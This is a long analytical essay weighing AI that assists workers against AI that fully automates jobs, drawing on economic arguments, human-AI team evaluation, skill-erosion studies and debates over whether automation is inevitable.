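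Most models wait for the user to finish before they answer, and they perceive nothing new while answering. If someone asks an ordinary voice model to count their push-ups, it may agree and then stay silent because it is waiting for them to speak again. Thinking Machines instead trained a model that takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats this continuously. It can speak while it listens, as a live translator does, or interrupt when it sees a programmer write a bug.

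A model that has to respond this fast can't think for long. When a question needs more thought, the interaction model passes the whole conversation to a second model, which reasons and uses tools in the background. The interaction model keeps talking with the user and brings in the results as they arrive. So the system contains an agent that works alone, but the user can still add information or change the request while it works.

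Thinking Machines compared the model with voice systems from OpenAI and Google. The table gives some of the company's results. Shorter delays and higher scores are better.

| Model | Delay before replying (seconds) | Handling interruptions and background speech | Intelligence and following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' interaction model | 0.40 | 77.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | 1.18 | 46.8 | 37.6 |
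| GPT-realtime-2.0, most reasoning | 1.63 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 | 54.3 | 26.8 |

These are good results for conversation. But the interruption test plays recorded speech to the model and checks its responses, without anyone trying to do work with it. The test shows that the model can keep up with a person, which is necessary for working together, but not that the two achieve more.

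Live exchange also limits a model's capability. OpenAI's model scored higher on intelligence when it had time to reason, and Thinking Machines said its larger models were still too slow for live use. Very long sessions were difficult too, because continuous sound and video quickly fill the model's memory.

When Thinking Machines announced its interactive system, VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* reported that neither the public nor businesses could use it yet. The company planned a limited preview within months and a wider release later in 2026. In July, the company's *Inkling* (2026) announced a general model that anyone could download and modify, and still referred to the interactive system as one it had previewed.

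Letting people steer a task that takes an agent hours is harder still. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offers $100,000 each for projects on interactivity, and lists this among the problems it wants researchers to work on. It says developers currently optimise agents to finish long tasks without human feedback. Even with a faster model, a person who checks in after three hours needs to find out what the agent has decided and which decisions are still easy to change.

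The order in which the person and the AI contribute matters too. Kulveit and colleagues cite a writing experiment by Chen and Chan in which the AI either wrote most of the text, as a "ghostwriter", or commented on what a person had written, as a "sounding board". The comments helped non-experts produce work closer in quality to that of experts. The ghostwriter harmed experts' work because the AI's draft anchored their thinking. A developer could build both versions from the same model.

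### Measuring the agent and measuring the pair

METR's time horizon depends on an agent's chance of completing a task alone. A version for teams would use the chance that a person and the agent succeed together. It would also have to specify how skilled the person was, how much experience they had with the agent and how much time they spent.

Anthropic publishes a similar measure, an estimate of the longest tasks that people complete with its models in real use. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this tacitly measures the user and model as a team, since users choose suitable tasks, correct the model and do parts of the work themselves. The figure is therefore hard to interpret, because it could rise if the model improved or if its users became more skilled or more ambitious.

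In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how a person and an AI perform as a team. They would record the quality, consistency and originality of the work, and the time it took. They would also record how much the person learned, how much mental effort the work required, whether the person relied on the AI when they should, and whether they felt in control. Finally, they would assess the collaboration itself, including the time spent on communication and how well the pair recovered from misunderstandings.

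These measures can conflict, since a student who copies an answer from an AI hands in better work but learns less. In one *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) test, a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer. A model scores well if it gives the background the student needs but not the solution. The same response would fail a benchmark that scored the finished answer.

Testing a person and an AI as a team can also change which model looks best, and can reveal problems that a developer would miss by testing only the AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate by itself could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

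They would keep tests of AI working alone, which a driverless car needs. They suggest using such tests to screen every version cheaply, simulated people to try out designs for collaboration, and real participants to test systems close to release.

The best objection to testing people and AI together is cost. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people and AI together could judge 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The study needed three judgements of each item without AI, three with one kind of AI help and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Each kind of help used a different AI model, and the budget did not cover testing both kinds with both models. Testing one kind of help with a new model would take another 11,871 judgements, whereas a developer could repeat a test of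 the model alone without recruiting anyone.

With one kind of help, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but their accuracy on the questions that the AI got wrong when it answered alone fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The study was not designed to prove that the help caused this drop. A developer that wants people to catch the AI's mistakes would still need to report the two figures separately, which takes more data than reporting only the average.

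Detecting a small improvement takes a large sample. If a new version of a product raises the share of people who finish a task correctly from 70 to 75 per cent, a developer needs about 1,250 people with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Wu and colleagues paid participants $10 for conversations that averaged 28 minutes. At that rate, the comparison would cost about $25,000. With lawyers at $200 an hour, it would cost nearly $240,000. A large developer can afford that before an important release, but not for every change its engineers make in a week.

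Results from people are also hard to repeat. A participant can't come fresh to the same task twice, and people's habits change as they get used to a product, so a result from January may not hold in June even if the model is the same. Developers can reset simulated users, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that these probably lack the fatigue, biases, moods and variety of real people. This mattered in the two training experiments, which both found much of their improvement with simulated people but needed real ones to reveal how the assistants felt to use. Researchers could lower the cost by sharing test platforms and pools of participants, as clinical trials do, but testing a human-AI team will probably remain slower than running an automated test overnight.

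### One contract reviewer, built twice

A product that reviews supply contracts shows how these choices fit together. The table describes two versions, both built on the same general model.

| Stage | Built to work alone | Built to assist a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Contracts paired with the final marked-up versions | Successive drafts, the reasons for changes, and records of what lawyers asked their clients |
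| Training reward | Match with an expert's final mark-up | Quality of the contract the lawyer approves, less her time, plus how well she can explain it |
| Speed | Half an hour is acceptable | A second or two for most questions |
| Interface | Upload a contract and receive a marked-up copy | Clause-by-clause suggestions, with sources and doubts, that the lawyer can change as the review proceeds |
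| Main test | Share of planted faults found by the AI | Faults found by lawyers with the product, without it, and by the AI alone |
| Price | $60 per contract | $400 per lawyer per month |

Suppose a contract makes the buyer pay for any damage caused by a faulty part. A lawyer would normally delete that clause, but this supplier is the only company that makes the part, and the buyer's managers have decided to accept the risk. A model built to work alone follows the usual practice and deletes the clause, unless someone mentioned the decision when uploading the contract. A model built to assist flags the clause and asks the lawyer about it. She answers in one sentence, and the model takes her answer into account when it reaches the insurance clause two pages later.

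Training data for the assisting version would be much harder to buy. Unger and Narayanan list law among the professions with no public record of how the work is done, and a firm's drafts are usually confidential. The developer might have to work with a few firms and pay their lawyers to explain changes as they make them. Finished contracts are easier to find, since some companies have to publish important ones.

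The prices also encourage different behaviour. Say a lawyer costs $150 an hour and spends two hours on each contract, so each review costs $300. With the assisting version, she needs one hour per contract and can review 160 a month, at $152.50 each including the subscription. The version that works alone costs $60 per contract. An employer will want her involved only if her involvement is worth at least $92.50 per contract. If she prevented a $20,000 mistake in one of every 200 contracts, it would be worth $100 per contract.

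A seller that charges for each contract reviewed earns the same whether the customer employs ten lawyers or none. A seller that charges for each lawyer using the product has a reason to keep lawyers employed, but can still lose income if the product works well. If it lets ten lawyers each do twice as much and the customer has no more contracts to review, the customer may keep only five of them, which would halve the seller's income. The seller might then be tempted to charge by the contract too.

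### Can a good collaborator also replace people?

Someone who favours full automation could reply that the assisting version is already close to replacing the lawyer. It has learned from her drafts and reasoning, it can identify doubtful clauses, and it has a record of how she settled them. Her employer could tell it to use its best guess instead of asking her.

The published methods support this objection. Ellis and colleagues train an assistant to write whatever is predictable, with no fixed limit on how much it writes. A model that gets better at predicting a programmer will write more of the program at the same threshold. They expect to extend the method to agents that take actions the user would predictably have taken. CollabLLM depends on a model that can simulate the user, and a company with a good enough simulation of its customer could let it answer the questions in the customer's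 place.

But imitation is limited by the information available. The simulated user in CollabLLM can answer because Wu and colleagues tell it the goal. Nobody had told the contract reviewer that the managers would accept the risk, and it could not have worked this out from earlier contracts. When a task depends on facts or wishes that an agent has not been told and cannot infer, even a very capable agent has to ask, guess, or get access to records of them. How often agents lack this information varies between jobs, and they will lack it less often as companies connect them to more company email and meetings.

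The two kinds of development can go closely together, as they do at Thinking Machines. The company wants people to stay involved in the work, but it reported in November that its newest model had improved particularly in "long-horizon autonomous work". This is consistent with its mission, because its interaction model needs a capable agent in the background. Customers can also run that agent without the interaction model.

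Skill at working alone doesn't carry over as well to working with people. GPT-4o, a much more capable model than the one Wu and colleagues trained, asked for clarification on only 15 per cent of ambiguous questions. GPT-4o is old now, but the developer that found its own frontier model less useful for interactive work was describing a much more recent system. An agent can work well alone and still be difficult to work with if nobody has trained it to ask questions, explain itself or respond quickly.

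The objection is therefore right that training for collaboration can't be relied on to protect people from automation. The training is still useful, because a customer who wants to keep people involved needs a product that lets them take part. To guarantee their involvement, a developer would have to restrict what the product can do without them, for example by preventing the contract reviewer from finishing until a lawyer had decided certain clauses. The customer might then pay somebody to click "approve" on all of them, or buy from a competitor whose product didn't require those decisions.

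## The arguments for aiming at augmentation

An assistant costs more to train and test than an agent that works alone, and the developer can't make customers keep a person involved in the work. A developer therefore needs a good reason to aim at augmentation. Some of the reasons economists and developers give would hold however capable AI became. Others apply only while AI makes mistakes or lacks knowledge that people have.

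### Bargaining power

*The Turing Trap* takes its name from a situation in which most people have lost their economic power and, with it, the political power to get it back. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people have influence largely because employers need their work and governments need the taxes on it.
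2. Full automation would end that need.
3. Nothing else would reliably give people as much influence.
4. Full automation would therefore leave most people with little power, which is a reason to build AI that keeps their work valuable.

Brynjolfsson explains the first premise partly in terms of who can own knowledge. Nobody can take what an experienced engineer knows out of her head and sell it, so a company that depends on her has to pay her well and listen to her. Once a model contains the same knowledge, the company can own and copy that knowledge. So even a tool that assists workers can weaken their bargaining power if it records how they work.

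Drago and Laine start from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has little to gain from educating its citizens. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies funded by AI to have even less reason to invest in people, because AI could also replace soldiers and officials and, unlike oil, would never run out.

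The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Citizens could receive a share of AI profits through the tax system, or own part of the companies. Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Pensioners also keep considerable political influence after they stop working.

Brynjolfsson accepts that the output of a fully automated economy could be shared widely, but he thinks the recipients would be too weak to stop anyone from reducing their share later. He compares this to free trade. Economists advised countries to trade as much as possible and compensate those who lost out, but the winners gained power and did not compensate the losers.

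Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and that other resource-rich countries have fared very differently from one another. Between 1971 and 2010 child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, although both were autocracies with similar resource income per person. Drago and Laine attribute Oman's welfare spending to its rulers' fear of revolt, a fear that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones might no longer have.

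Drago and Laine cite research in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere, so Norway may be the better guide for rich democracies. But oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work. Pensioners live among workers who expect pensions themselves. No democracy has yet faced a situation in which nobody needs its citizens' labour, so the argument establishes a serious risk but not the default outcome that Drago and Laine describe.

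They don't expect augmentation to last forever, either. They want to prolong it so that people have time to strengthen democratic institutions and acquire AI systems, skills and capital of their own. Their long-term answer is therefore close to the broad ownership an objector would propose, but they want people to secure it while people still have bargaining power.

That period may be shorter than they hoped. In April 2025 they cited a trend that put AI almost seven years away from completing month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time. If the length of tasks that models complete half the time keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as reported this November, it will grow from a week to a month in just over seven months. Half is a much looser standard than 80 per cent, but the difference in pace is still large.

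### The new tasks that markets neglect

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five categories:

| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
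| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need electricians with new skills | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for established experts | Could rise or fall |

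Only technologies that create new tasks count as unambiguously pro-worker, a much stricter standard than most developers' idea of augmentation. A tool that helps a lawyer draft faster is labour-augmenting, but she could still earn less if the price of legal work fell faster than her output rose.

Acemoglu and his co-authors imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn about $79,000 a year in the United States. The first guides untrained people through repairs, so airlines no longer have to pay for expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but also helps novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no workers to displace. Acemoglu and his co-authors prefer the third tool, but admit that such cases may be rare.

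Their argument has three premises:

1. Tools that create new expert work do more for workers than tools that take over existing work.
2. Developers could build many more such tools with AI.
3. Companies and researchers invest less in them than would be best for society.
4. So developers and governments should put more effort into them.

For the second premise, Acemoglu and colleagues describe tools that people are already using or testing. The clearest result comes from a Chinese delivery platform, whose couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings. Couriers with hearing impairments received worse reviews until the platform added a chatbot that turned their text into speech and customers' speech into text, which closed the gap. Other examples fit the definition less well. Schneider Electric's assistant reportedly halved the time engineers spent on maintenance reports, but that is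 a labour-augmenting gain unless the engineers use the saved time for something new. Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on the assistant's effect on wages.

The third premise has the least evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much investment goes in each direction. A sceptic can say that companies would already be building these tools if customers found them worth buying.

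Their best reply is that a firm can profit from automation that makes society poorer. Suppose a firm earns 100 a day from a successful product and pays its specialised workers 50, although they could earn only 30 elsewhere. Shareholders get the other 50. If a machine replaced the workers, the firm would have 60 left after paying for it. The firm buys the machine because shareholders gain 10, but the workers lose 20, so total income falls by 10. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

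They add that AI companies have built their skills and sales around automation, that many researchers treat AGI as the field's highest goal, and that American taxes favour equipment and software over staff. Brynjolfsson compares two firms with the same profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but only the first generates payroll taxes and taxes on wages. This makes a bias towards automation likely, though it doesn't show how large it is.

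Acemoglu and colleagues make nine policy proposals. American governments pay for much of the country's health care and schooling, so they could set goals for AI in both sectors and buy tools that meet them. Governments would need their own AI experts to do this well. They could also fund research on how AI can work with people, and hold prize competitions so that officials don't have to pick winners in advance. Other proposals would equalise taxes on labour and equipment, enforce competition law against dominant AI companies, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and protect people whose expertise companies use to train models. The ninth would relax licensing rules so that, for example, nurses with better tools could do more of what doctors do.

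The economist Joshua Gans writes in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he shares the wish for more equal outcomes but doesn't know what pro-worker AI is, and after reading the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, he doubts that anyone does. One of the paper's comparisons supports him. The paper classes an AI assistant that coaches cleaners through their work as potentially pro-worker, but not the app Amazon uses to direct and monitor delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is much the same and attribute the difference to intention. They can't say whether employers will end up using the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too.

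Gans's objection is strongest against grants and public purchases, because an official would have to predict a tool's effects before paying for it. It is much weaker against the proposals on tax and competition, which don't require anyone to classify a product. Brynjolfsson favours broad tax and training incentives for this reason.

### Knowledge that people gain by doing the work

Thinking Machines makes an argument that doesn't depend on market failure. It combines Hayek's point about scattered knowledge with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that people know a good deal they can't put into words.

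1. Most valuable work depends on knowledge that is local, changes constantly and is partly impossible to write down.
2. People gain this knowledge by doing the work.
3. AI can't get enough of it without them.
4. AI will therefore achieve more by working with people than by replacing them.

But an AI agent inside a firm can also learn by doing the work. An agent that runs a shop records every sale, tries new displays and learns from the results, as the shopkeeper did. Hayek was arguing against a distant planner, and a separate agent in each shop would be as close to local conditions as a person. His argument therefore supports spreading AI widely more than it supports keeping people in those jobs.

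Part of the argument holds despite this objection. An agent can't taste a sauce, and customers may tell a familiar shopkeeper things they would not tell a machine. Employees also have some control over what they reveal. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that few people would willingly train an apprentice who was going to replace them, so experts at a company that announced full automation might stop explaining their decisions. The company could still record what they did, but it would miss much of their reasoning. These obstacles would slow an automating company, but better sensors and longer records would gradually reduce most of them.

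AI depends on people most for knowledge of what they want, because they are the source of it. Thinking Machines applies the same reasoning to values. It warns that if a few companies decide the values of everyone's AI, whoever takes control of those companies gains enormous power. Each lab also uses its current model to help train and judge the next, so one set of traits can pass from model to model. Thinking Machines wants many organisations and individuals to shape their own models. These concerns are a good reason to have many differently trained models, but they are not in themselves a reason to prefer augmentation to automation, because a model could follow its owner's values perfectly and still do all the owner's work.

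### Halfway across the canyon

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika concede that automation is sometimes better. They write that it would be silly to collaborate with a car's transmission. But they object to automating work before the technology is ready. They compare this to jumping halfway across a canyon, which is not a first step towards jumping the whole way.

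1. A tool that replaces an expert has to be almost flawless, but a tool that helps an expert can be useful despite its mistakes.
2. AI is not yet almost flawless at most expert work, so experts have to stay as a safeguard.
3. Tools built to replace experts make them worse at being a safeguard.
4. Until AI can do such work reliably, developers should build tools that help experts do it.

One of Autor and Manyika's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off and returned control to the pilots. They had little recent practice at flying by hand and faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They put a working aircraft into a stall and did not recover. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. Pilots who use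 it keep flying the plane, so they stay in practice and never have to take over suddenly. Airlines have found that it leads to fewer damaged tails and burst tyres than automatic landing.

Autor and Manyika describe an experiment with CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays better than two-thirds of radiologists. Radiologists often overruled the tool when its predictions were confident and deferred to it when they were uncertain. Autor and Manyika write that the radiologists' accuracy fell, but the researchers they quote conclude only that it did not improve on average. Either way, a tool that outperformed most radiologists on its own did not help them read X-rays more accurately on average. In a different study of 2,133 medical cases, they report, doctors and AI together were right 15 to 20 per cent more often than AI alone, which would justify keeping a doctor involved.

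The first premise is too strong. Autor and Manyika themselves mention self-checkout tills and automated phone lines, which companies use widely although they work badly. Automation benefits a company if it saves more than its failures cost. Suppose a programmer needs eight hours for a task, and an agent succeeds half the time. If she can check its work in one hour, letting it try first takes her five hours on average, three fewer than doing the task herself. She always spends one hour checking, and half the time she spends another eight doing the task.

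Supporters can reply by limiting the premise to work where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to catch in time. A programmer can run tests before anyone uses the code, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 had only minutes to correct their mistakes. With that limit, the argument is convincing for aircraft and hospitals but weak for much software.

The canyon comparison also wrongly equates developing a technology with relying on it. Coding agents improved through several years of incomplete automation, and developers used the agents' failures to decide what to train next. A company can keep attempting full automation in its laboratory while giving doctors a tool built to help them. Autor and Manyika expected AI to remain unready for most of the next decade, so their argument is about timing, and their advice will apply to fewer jobs as AI becomes more reliable.

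### Losing the skill to check

Altman and Pachocki called full automation dangerous because AI might drift away from people's goals. Somebody would have to notice if it did, which leads to an argument about skill:

1. People can keep AI safe only if some of them can tell when its work is wrong.
2. They need to practise the work themselves to keep that ability.
3. Full automation would end the practice.
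4. Full automation would therefore leave people unable to keep AI safe.

Experiments support part of the second premise. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics. Compared with students who never had AI, those with unrestricted access did better during practice but worse on a later test without it. A tutor version with built-in support for learning largely avoided this harm.

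*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) brings together several randomised trials with adults and students. Shen and Tamkin asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and didn't finish significantly faster. In other trials with a total of 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

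Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall result in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. A logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), fits this pattern. Participants asked for help more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was unavailable. In all of these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been weaker or less interested.

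These experiments are about learning something new. The best-known evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors, working without AI, found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

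The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. It also notes that the doctors did not find significantly fewer advanced growths or fewer adenomas per procedure, although a loss of skill would be expected to reduce both. The result justifies little more than running better studies.

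Almost everyone in this research used AI as an assistant, so the evidence counts against careless augmentation as well as automation. It also supports using tools that explain and give hints rather than tools that supply the answer. Full automation would presumably be worse, since people would not practise at all, but no experiment has tested that.

A defender of automation could deny that people need to be able to do work in order to judge it, and would be right where faults are visible or a program can find them. Diners can judge a meal without knowing how to cook, and a computer can check a formal proof. But when faults are hidden, the checker needs much of the expert's own knowledge. A diner can't taste that the cook left the rice out overnight, and a client may not discover a badly drafted clause for ten years.

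People could also practise deliberately, as pilots do in simulators. This would work for a small group of supervisors if someone paid for it. A firm with 20 reviewers who each spent one day a week working without AI would pay the equivalent of four full-time salaries for practice. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that firms tend to cut this kind of spending because AI's output makes them think they have replaced the skill behind it. They then hire fewer juniors and notice the lost skill only when something breaks. The paper offers a theory and no new data, but it identifies a problem that simulators alone would not solve, which is how to train the next generation of supervisors, who will never have done the job.

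### Whether a life without work would be worse

Altman and Pachocki also called full automation unfulfilling. Drago and Laine give a more specific version of that worry:

1. People need a realistic chance to achieve something that matters beyond their own circle.
2. For most people, that chance comes from useful work.
3. If AI did all work better, nothing else would offer the same chance.
4. Full automation would therefore make life worse even if everyone were rich.

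In the best case Drago and Laine foresee, society would resemble a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway. Money would buy superhuman labour in every field, so nobody could use talent or effort to overtake the people who were already rich when AI arrived. A family might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. They also doubt that anyone would care about a stranger's poetry or philosophy when AI produced better work.

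Chess suggests they are too pessimistic about that. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, but people still play the game and still study and admire its human champions. Many jobs give people little chance to achieve anything they care about, and plenty of people find purpose in their families, sport or voluntary work. The second premise is false of many careers, though it is true of some.

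But a chess champion wins admiration without gaining much power outside chess. Drago and Laine's more serious worry is that outsiders could no longer displace the people in charge by founding a company, making a discovery or leading a movement. Hobbies would not replace that chance, and augmentation would preserve it only if people still had work that could make such a difference. Someone employed to approve an agent's decisions all day would have no more power to change the world than someone without a job.

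## The arguments for full automation

Supporters of full automation often claim both that it is unavoidable and that it is good, but either claim could be true without the other. If full automation is unavoidable, a developer that builds only assistants gives up income without changing the outcome, even if that outcome is bad. People should want full automation sooner if it is good, but they might still prevent it.

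Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, argue at length in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can prevent full automation, and much more briefly that nobody should want to. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who shares much of their determinism, criticizes the second argument for taking up "a paragraph and a half" and offering no evidence.

### Could anyone prevent it?

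The argument for inevitability runs roughly as follows:

1. Once a technology becomes possible, somebody soon invents it.
2. Societies can't refuse a technology that brings large, quick advantages and has no good substitute.
3. AI that does whole jobs will bring such advantages, and AI that assists people won't be a good substitute for it.
4. Somebody will therefore build AI that does whole jobs, and a company that abstains only leaves the work to others.

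Barnett and his co-founders cite simultaneous inventions as evidence for the first step. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his co-founders also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

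One argument for automating whole jobs is a comparison of two ways to clean rooms. A person using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, so the number of people limits how many rooms can be cleaned. A factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

The inventions show that the absence of one inventor rarely matters for long. They are weaker evidence about technologies that people could have developed but didn't, because nobody records those. *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply by Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, gives the wheel as an example. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that handcarts and wheelbarrows don't need any. A society can evidently know about a useful technology and leave it unused for centuries. This is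 easier when no rival is using it, though, and AI developers have many rivals.

Nuclear power and human cloning are more recent cases of restraint. Barnett and colleagues reply that countries could give up reactors because they had coal, oil and gas, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Drago objects that their theory can't be refuted, because they can say that any technology people refuse wasn't decisive. That is too harsh, because their explanations rest on facts that hold whether or not people refused the technology. Coal was available before anyone restricted reactors, and a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up. But Barnett and colleagues concede that people can refuse a technology when they have a good substitute, so whether people can refuse full automation depends largely on how good AI assistants can become.

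Drago thinks a deliberate effort could make AI assistants good enough. Governments subsidised solar and wind power before either could compete, and large-scale production then made them cheap. He expects assistants to improve in the same way, because they have more potential customers than agents that replace staff and so would get faster feedback. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds AI for individuals.) The comparison with energy is imperfect, because a better solar panel doesn't make coal power cheaper, but a better assistant usually contains a better model, which somebody else can run as an agent.

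The example of encryption seems to support the Mechanize founders' argument better. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and by their account the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Training a frontier model is easier to restrict because it takes a lot of hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would therefore cover most of that computing power.

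A trained model, however, is as easy to copy as encryption software. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October, estimate that the best model anyone can download is about six or seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Any restriction would have to cover downloadable models too.

Nuclear weapons are the founders' main example of a technology with no substitute. Many countries did build them, but only nine have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. So a technology can be unique and extremely powerful without everyone adopting it. Full automation requires adoption, because AI has to do the work, not just be capable of it. The comparison isn't exact, since a country can benefit from a bomb without using it but benefits from an AI agent only by putting it to work. Still, even if somebody will build such agents, it doesn't follow that every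 country will let them do every job.

### What a few years are worth

Barnett and his co-founders accept that restrictions can delay a technology, and write that a company can choose to "hasten" full automation. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help. Drago compares this to preaching predestination while trying to convert people, and says that nobody needs to work for something inevitable. There is no contradiction if the engineers affect only the date, but in that case an engineer could also help delay automation by declining to join Mechanize.

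Drago argues AI itself arrived early because of choices like this. Google published the design behind today's language models even though keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. He also thinks a shortage of talented researchers gives each of them unusual influence.

If one company held back, it would probably delay full automation very little. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, with Google's close behind. If any one of the three had stopped, customers could have bought something similar from the other two. The inevitability argument is therefore strong against a company that wants to hold back alone, but much weaker against rules that bind all of them. Kulveit, an AI researcher, says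 in a response to the essay that it ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating, though he admits that humanity isn't very coordinated now.

Delaying full automation could save or lose many lives. About 60 million people die each year. If full automation would prevent a tenth of those deaths from the day it arrived, a three-year delay would lead to 18 million more deaths. But if the extra three years also reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, that reduction would save 80 million lives on average, given a population of about 8 billion. The two effects would balance if the reduction were a little over 0.2 points. These assumptions are invented, and nobody knows the real figures. But even if full automation is inevitable, the value of delaying it depends on how dangerous it would be and how well people would use the extra time.

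### When people stop adding value

The claim that assistants can't substitute for agents rests on a further argument about what people contribute:

1. A firm gains from keeping a person in the work only while the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone.
2. As AI improves, people add less, and eventually they make the result worse.
3. AI is improving at most kinds of work.
4. Firms that keep people in the work will eventually lose to firms that don't.

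Chess is the usual precedent. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, began promoting matches the following year in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their machines and concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a strong computer.

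Chess programs then kept improving. A person who overrules one of the best programs today usually makes its play worse, so the period in which people could improve a program's play lasted perhaps a decade or two. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, the strongest players now draw nearly all their games.

Other work may not follow the same course as chess. As Thinking Machines points out, chess has a fixed goal and the machine can see the whole board, whereas an AI contract reviewer can't see what the buyer's managers have privately decided.

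*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers more varied work, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, so that it could calculate synergy, the pair's advantage over whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone, so the typical experiment found uplift without synergy.

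Pairs of people and AI lost most clearly when they had to make a decision, such as whether a review was fake. They did significantly better at creating things, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Pairing helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. This is consistent with the history of chess, and it weakens the case that partnership will survive simply because both partners are good.

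In most of these experiments, however, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. That is only one way to divide the work, and it gives people many chances to reject good advice or accept bad advice. The AI systems were also much weaker than today's, and many could do only one narrow task.

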